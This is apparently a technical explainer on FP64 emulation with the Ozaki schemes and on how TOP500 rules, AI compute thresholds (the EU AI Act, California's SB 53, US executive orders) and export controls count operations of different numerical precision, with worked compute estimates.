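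Slow FP64 hardware can limit even programs whose speed normally depends on memory bandwidth. Matsuoka's example is a stencil, which updates each point of a grid from its own value and those of its six neighbours. It does about half an operation per byte, so the B300's memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes a second could support about 4 teraflops, but the chip's native FP64 circuits reach only about 1.3.

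NVIDIA offers emulation, in which software assembles 64-bit results from many low-precision operations. The company added it to cuBLAS, its linear-algebra library, in October 2025.

### The Ozaki scheme

The method behind this emulation is the Ozaki scheme, named after the mathematician Katsuhisa Ozaki. It splits each long number into short slices, multiplies the slices exactly and adds the products. Suppose the hardware can multiply only two-digit numbers and the task is 1,234 × 5,678. The slices are 12 and 34, and 56 and 78:

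- 12 × 56 = 672, which counts 10,000 times: 6,720,000
- 12 × 78 = 936, which counts 100 times: 93,600
- 34 × 56 = 1,904, which counts 100 times: 190,400
- 34 × 78 = 2,652, which counts once: 2,652

The total, 7,006,652, is exact. For matrices, each slice is a matrix of short numbers, so each line above becomes one low-precision matrix multiplication. The running totals need enough digits to hold every sum without rounding.

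Multiplying two matrices split into s slices each takes s² products. A program that can tolerate a small error may skip the products of the lowest slices, which affect only the last digits, leaving s(s + 1)/2.

| Slices per matrix | All products | Without the smallest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 10 |
| 8 | 64 | 36 |
| 14 | 196 | 105 |

An INT8 number holds 7 bits and a sign, so eight slices cover the 53 bits of an FP64 mantissa. The E4M3 version of FP8 has only 4 bits of precision, so a plain split needs 14 slices.

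A newer version, Ozaki II, avoids this quadratic growth by using remainders. To multiply 23 by 34, divide both by 9, 10 and 11 and keep only the remainders, which are 5, 3 and 1 for 23 and 7, 4 and 1 for 34. Multiplying them in pairs gives 35, 12 and 1, which leave remainders of 8, 2 and 1 when divided by 9, 10 and 11. The only number from 0 to 989 with those three remainders is 782, the correct product. More digits require more divisors, but the number of multiplications grows only in proportion to the number of divisors. Matsuoka's FP8 version needs three multiplications per divisor plus one more, so 12 divisors require 37, about a third of the 105 that slicing would need.

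### Is FP8 enough?

Matsuoka argues that FP8 hardware can do most of the matrix work in scientific computing at FP64-grade accuracy, so chips don't need large FP64 units. The emulated speeds behind this argument are projections, calculated by dividing a chip's dense FP8 peak by 37. Rubin's peak of 17.5 petaflops gives the 473 teraflops in the table, and the B300's 5 petaflops gives 135 teraflops. NVIDIA's own figure for Rubin is about 200 teraflops, or 42% of the projected maximum. A companion paper contains measured traces of the matrix sizes that programs use, but Matsuoka leaves the speed measurements that would test the projections to a planned Part 3.

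Early versions of the model put Rubin's ceiling at about 108 teraflops, because third-party listings gave an FP8 speed of only 4 petaflops. They also left out the work of converting FP64 numbers into remainders, an omission that three NVIDIA reviewers pointed out. When a program multiplies a sparse matrix by a vector, it uses each coefficient only once, so the conversion can take more work than the multiplication. Given the conversion overhead of NVIDIA's current software, Matsuoka assigns these multiplications back to the native FP64 circuits. Sparse problems are common in science, so this is a large exception to the claim in the paper's title.

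Matsuoka also projects that a three-dimensional Fourier transform, which many simulations use to break a field into waves, would take 63 to 87 milliseconds on a B300 for a grid of 1,024 points in each direction. It would take 12.9 milliseconds if memory speed were the only limit. The paper's formal claim is therefore narrower than its title. Matsuoka describes FP8 as a "candidate dominant multiplication substrate" for the kinds of matrix work the paper surveys, and keeps native FP64 as a fallback.

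AMD doubts that emulation can replace native FP64, partly because of ill-conditioned problems, in which a small error in the input or the arithmetic causes a large error in the answer. Slicing can introduce such errors by losing digits when numbers of very different sizes share a scale. If one row of a matrix contains both 9,000 and 0.1234, two-digit slices have to cover eight decimal places, from thousands to ten-thousandths. That takes four slices instead of two, and up to 16 products instead of 4. Native FP64 avoids this problem by giving each number its own exponent. Emulation software can add slices or switch to native FP64 when it detects a wide range, but both take time.

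AMD also objects that emulation doesn't fully comply with IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic. The standard defines special values such as infinity, negative zero and "not a number" (the result of an invalid operation). Integer slices and remainders can't represent these directly, so the software has to handle them separately.

The third objection is memory use, and Matsuoka's own figures partly support it. Storing the remainders of a sparse matrix for reuse takes 2.83 times as much space as the original FP64 values. Matsuoka's remedy is to create the remainders on the chip and discard them after use, which saves the space but requires reconverting the numbers each time.

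NVIDIA's argument for emulation is stronger for large, well-scaled matrix multiplications, since 200 teraflops is six times Rubin's native FP64 speed. But the argument for native FP64 still holds for sparse or badly scaled problems, at least until someone publishes the missing measurements.

### What the TOP500 accepts

None of these techniques can raise a machine's position on the TOP500. TOP500 excludes algorithms that solve the system at lower precision "and then refine it iteratively", which rules out the HPL-MxP method. It also excludes "methods that emulate floating-point arithmetic in software using integer arithmetic", and shortcuts such as Strassen's method, which multiplies matrices with fewer operations than the number used to calculate the score. TOP500 gives comparability as the reason for these rules, so it would reject an emulated run even if the answer were as accurate as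 a native run's.

TOP500's call for entries doesn't date the emulation clause or mention FP8. The clause clearly covers slicing on INT8 circuits. The rule probably excludes FP8 emulation too, although someone could argue that the clause doesn't apply to FP8 circuits because they do floating-point arithmetic. The rule separately requires 64-bit operations, and an emulated run would do almost none in its matrix multiplications. Ozaki II also uses integer arithmetic to convert the numbers and reassemble the result.

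At NVIDIA's emulated FP64 rate, a rack of 144 Rubin chips would reach about 29 petaflops on matrix multiplication, but only its 5 petaflops of native FP64 can count towards a TOP500 score.

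## How laws and statistics count operations of different precision

Unlike the TOP500, the best-known laws that regulate AI models by computing power count every operation equally, however few bits it uses. They set a threshold for the total number of operations used to train a model, so a model trained on a slow machine can also pass it if the training runs for long enough.

### Thresholds without a format

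The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The Act treats such a model as a systemic risk and gives its provider extra duties, such as reporting serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers who don't comply.

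Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers" but doesn't specify how many bits those numbers have. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) tells providers to count all operations equally, "independently of floating-point precision".

Read literally, the Act's definition includes assignments, which only copy a value, although the Commission's own formulas count only arithmetic. It also leaves out integer operations, so a company that trained a model in INT8 could argue that most of the work doesn't count. That argument would be weaker for formats in which a block of integers shares a power-of-two scale, because the Act describes floating-point numbers as integers scaled by an exponent.

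California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, covers general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The law may soon change. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes the state government's November 2026 proposal for mandatory safety standards and independent testing. A draft US Senate bill would override state AI laws altogether, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

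California's wording follows Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required companies to report on models that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train. It also set a threshold for AI clusters, a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second (100 exaflops). Neither threshold specified a number format.

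When a threshold for peak speed doesn't specify a number format, the amount of hardware needed to reach it varies widely. Reaching 100 exaflops takes about 1.5 million H100s in FP64, 101,000 in dense FP16 and 25,000 in sparse FP8. El Capitan's FP8 peak exceeds 100 exaflops only with sparsity. Fifteen of the Rubin racks that NVIDIA announced in June 2026 would reach 100 exaflops at their advertised AI speed.

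US export controls specify the numerical precision at which computing power is measured. They define a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops in FP64, or 200 petaflops in FP32, within 41,600 cubic feet (KPMG, 2022). Reaching the FP64 threshold takes about 1,500 H100s using their Tensor Cores, or about 3,000 without them.

### Two ways to estimate a training run

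A provider can estimate its training operations from the model or from the hardware. The Commission accepts any method that the provider judges accurate to within 30%.

For most large language models, the count from the model is

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations again, which makes six in all. One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The formula contains no speed and no format, so the total is the same in FP4 as in FP64.

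An estimate of training compute based on parameters and tokens should count only the parameters the model uses for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly put the model over the EU threshold.

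The count from the hardware is

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L the running time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the utilisation. The Commission defines H only as "peak theoretical performance", so the provider has to choose a format. Any format works as long as U is a share of the same peak.

Suppose 20,000 H100s train a model in BF16 for 60 days at 40% of their dense 16-bit peak. Sixty days is 5.184 million seconds, so the total is

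20,000 × 5.184 × 10^6 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

The table shows how the total changes if someone keeps the 40% utilisation but uses a different peak. The last column gives the utilisation that would produce the correct total with that peak.

| Peak inserted | Teraflops per chip | Total at 40%, FLOP | Over 10^25 (EU)? | Over 10^26 (California)? | Matching utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
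| FP64, Tensor Cores | 67 | 2.8 × 10^24 | no | no | 591% |
| 16-bit, dense (correct) | 990 | 4.1 × 10^25 | yes | no | 40% |
| FP8, dense | 1,979 | 8.2 × 10^25 | yes | no | 20% |
| FP8, sparse | 3,958 | 1.6 × 10^26 | yes | yes | 10% |

The same run can therefore fall below both thresholds, between them or above both. The FP64 mistake is easy to catch because no chip can run at 591% of its peak. The sparse FP8 mistake is easier to miss because 10% utilisation is poor but possible. Counting operations from the model provides a check that doesn't depend on the chips' data sheet. A model that uses all of its 400 billion parameters for each of 17 trillion tokens needs about 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

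The Commission's hardware example also depends on the choice of precision. An image generator took 200,000 hours to train on A100 chips, and the guidelines assume a peak of 300 teraflops and a utilisation of 50%, which gives about 10^23 FLOP. The A100's dense 16-bit peak is 312 teraflops, so a reader who knows the chip can tell which format the guidelines assume. The example helps to justify the Commission's threshold of 10^23 FLOP for calling a model general-purpose. Using the chip's FP64 peak of 19.5 teraflops by mistake would give a total of 7 × 10^21 FLOP, far below that threshold.

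Training runs often mix number formats. DeepSeek trained V3 largely in FP8 on H800s, a version of the H100 with the same AI speed, and the main run took 2.66 million chip-hours. Dividing the run's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by that time gives about 343 teraflops per chip, which can be correctly described as either 35% of the 16-bit peak or 17% of the FP8 peak.

Utilisation figures can also differ in whether they include repeated calculations. Many training programs save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. Repeating the model's whole forward calculation raises the count from six operations per parameter and token to eight. The Commission lets providers leave these repeats out, but a hardware estimate includes them unless U has already been adjusted. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, covers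 both methods and the need for a standard one.

### Weighting operations by their length

US export controls on AI chips take precision into account. The rule that the Federal Register published as *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rates each chip by its total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation.

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The factor of 2 converts steps into operations, so TPP is the advertised teraflops times the number of bits. If the two numbers in a multiplication have different lengths, the longer one sets the bit length. Only dense peaks count, which excludes the doubling from sparsity. A chip that supports several formats gets its highest score. A score of 4,800 is enough to bring a data-centre chip under the controls, and lower scores can be enough for chips with high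 performance for their area. In August 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, still required exporters to state the total TPP on licence applications.

The scores below use the dense peaks from the earlier sections and NVIDIA's B300 ratings of 2.5 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic and 15 petaflops in FP4.

| Chip | TPP in FP64 | TPP at 16 bits | TPP at 8 bits | TPP in FP4 |
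|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 4,288 | 15,840 | 15,832 | no FP4 |
| AMD MI300A | 7,846 | 15,690 | 15,688 | no FP4 |
| LineShine processor | 3,859 | 3,859 | 7,680 (INT8) | no FP4 figure |
| NVIDIA B300 | 77 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |

An H100 scores almost the same at 16 and 8 bits because halving the number of bits doubles its speed. This pattern doesn't hold in FP64, where the H100 scores only 27% of its 16-bit figure and the B300 scores almost nothing. It also doesn't hold for the B300 in FP4, which the chip runs three times as fast as FP8 instead of twice as fast. LineShine's processor, which has no separate circuits for AI, has the same score from FP64 down to FP16.

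TPP uses a chip's highest score across number formats, which suits a rule about AI chips. A manufacturer can't get a chip under the limit by removing its FP64 circuits, and a format with half as many bits raises the score only if the chip runs it more than twice as fast. But TPP measures what a chip could do, so it can't replace a count of the operations in a training run.

### H100-equivalents and China's exaflops

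People who compile statistics on computing capacity also have to choose a number format. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, uses data they compiled with Epoch AI and compares machines mainly by their theoretical speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI also reports capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same speed. This unit is easier to picture than an exaflop, but the count still depends on the precision at which speeds are compared.

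LineShine matches about 11,000 H100s in FP16 and 41,000 in FP64. JUPITER contains 23,536 H100-class chips, so it has more than twice LineShine's computing power in FP16 but little more than half in FP64. A B200 matches 2.3 H100s at 16 bits and 0.6 of an H100 in FP64. The figure rises to about 4.5 if the B200 runs in FP4 and the H100 runs in FP8, the H100's shortest format.

National totals are harder to interpret when nobody states the number format. The news report that puzzled Eadline gave China's total as 197 exaflops and described a plan to reach 300 by 2025. Eadline assumed FP64 and calculated that adding about 100 exaflops would cost some $30 billion at El Capitan's price per exaflop.

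The numbers are far less strange in other formats. Reaching 197 exaflops would take 2.9 million H100s in FP64, but 199,000 in dense 16-bit arithmetic. The extra 100 exaflops would take about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits, which would cost roughly $3 billion at an assumed $30,000 each. These calculations don't establish which format the Chinese figure used, and ordinary servers probably made up part of the total. Eadline advised publishing the precision, the type of application and the achieved performance along with any such number.

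### Is a short operation worth as much?

Counting all operations equally makes sense if an FP8 or FP4 operation contributes about as much to a model as a 16-bit one. An early attempt to measure this was *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024), by Tanishq Kumar and colleagues, who ran over 465 training runs and tested their predictions on models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. They found that a model trained with fewer bits behaves like a smaller model. For weights stored in P bits, the effective number of parameters is roughly

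N × (1 − e^(−P/γ)),

where N is the real number and γ is a constant fitted to the experiments. With γ = 2.5, chosen here for illustration, a model keeps 99.8% of its effective parameters at 16 bits, 96% at 8 bits and 80% at 4 bits. Kumar and colleagues assumed that the cost of an operation is proportional to its bit length, as TPP does. On that assumption, the best precision for training came out at 7 to 8 bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 saves half the cost for a small loss, while going to 4 loses too much.

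Larger runs have since supported the result for FP8. DeepSeek compared FP8 and BF16 training on two smaller models before training V3, and the loss (a measure of prediction error) differed by less than 0.25%.

FP4 has done better than the 2024 results suggested. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), NVIDIA researchers trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, using FP4 for most of the matrix multiplications and longer formats for the most sensitive layers. The model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.62% for a version trained in FP8. The FP4 model's loss was about 1.5% worse late in training. In its *Nemotron 3* white paper of December 2025, NVIDIA announced that it was using FP4 for the two larger models in that family.

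The 12-billion-parameter run took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, so it is weak evidence about models trained with around 10^26 FLOP. In the paper's comparison of two 4-bit formats on a smaller model, MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens than NVFP4 to reach the same loss. MXFP4 shares one scale among 32 numbers, compared with 16 for NVFP4. A weight based on bit length would count operations in the two formats equally.

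### Does falling precision erode the thresholds?

Critics of compute thresholds argue that a fixed number of operations loses its meaning as technology changes. Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argues more generally that the relationship between computing power and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Shorter number formats appear to add to the problem, since they let the same chips perform more operations per day.

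At 40% utilisation, 20,000 H100s take 146 days to perform 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic and 73 days in FP8. The same number of Rubin GPUs, at 17.5 petaflops each in FP8, would take just over eight days and would pass the EU threshold in 20 hours. The shorter format accounts for a factor of two in the roughly 18-fold reduction from 146 days to eight, and the newer chip for a factor of nearly nine. Faster chips would have made the thresholds quicker to reach even if everyone had kept training in BF16.

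Weighting operations by bit length would make the count a worse measure of capability. A run of 10^26 FP8 operations would count as 5 × 10^25 16-bit operations and fall below California's threshold, although the resulting model would be nearly as capable as one trained in BF16. The evidence so far favours the Commission's equal count for a law that uses operations as a stand-in for capability. Weighting is better suited to a law about a company's resources.

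SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing, according to the California Assembly. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, 10^26 operations on H100s at 40% utilisation would cost about $140 million in 16-bit arithmetic and $70 million in FP8. The bill would therefore have covered the 16-bit run but not the FP8 run, even if both produced equally good models.

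Defenders of compute thresholds accept that the measure is crude. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use training compute as an initial filter to find models that deserve a closer look, and decide on safety measures by other means. Developers can estimate training compute before training starts, but can test a model's abilities only afterwards. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" but the most suitable one for now, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Article 51 lets the Commission designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if the model's capabilities or impact are great enough.

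This is a good answer to the objection about precision, because a filter can tolerate a factor of two. It is less convincing if the threshold stays fixed while chips become nine times as fast, because the filter then catches more and more ordinary models. France and Germany have pressed for a higher EU threshold, and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio support a revision, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. In April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, although observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP within months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).
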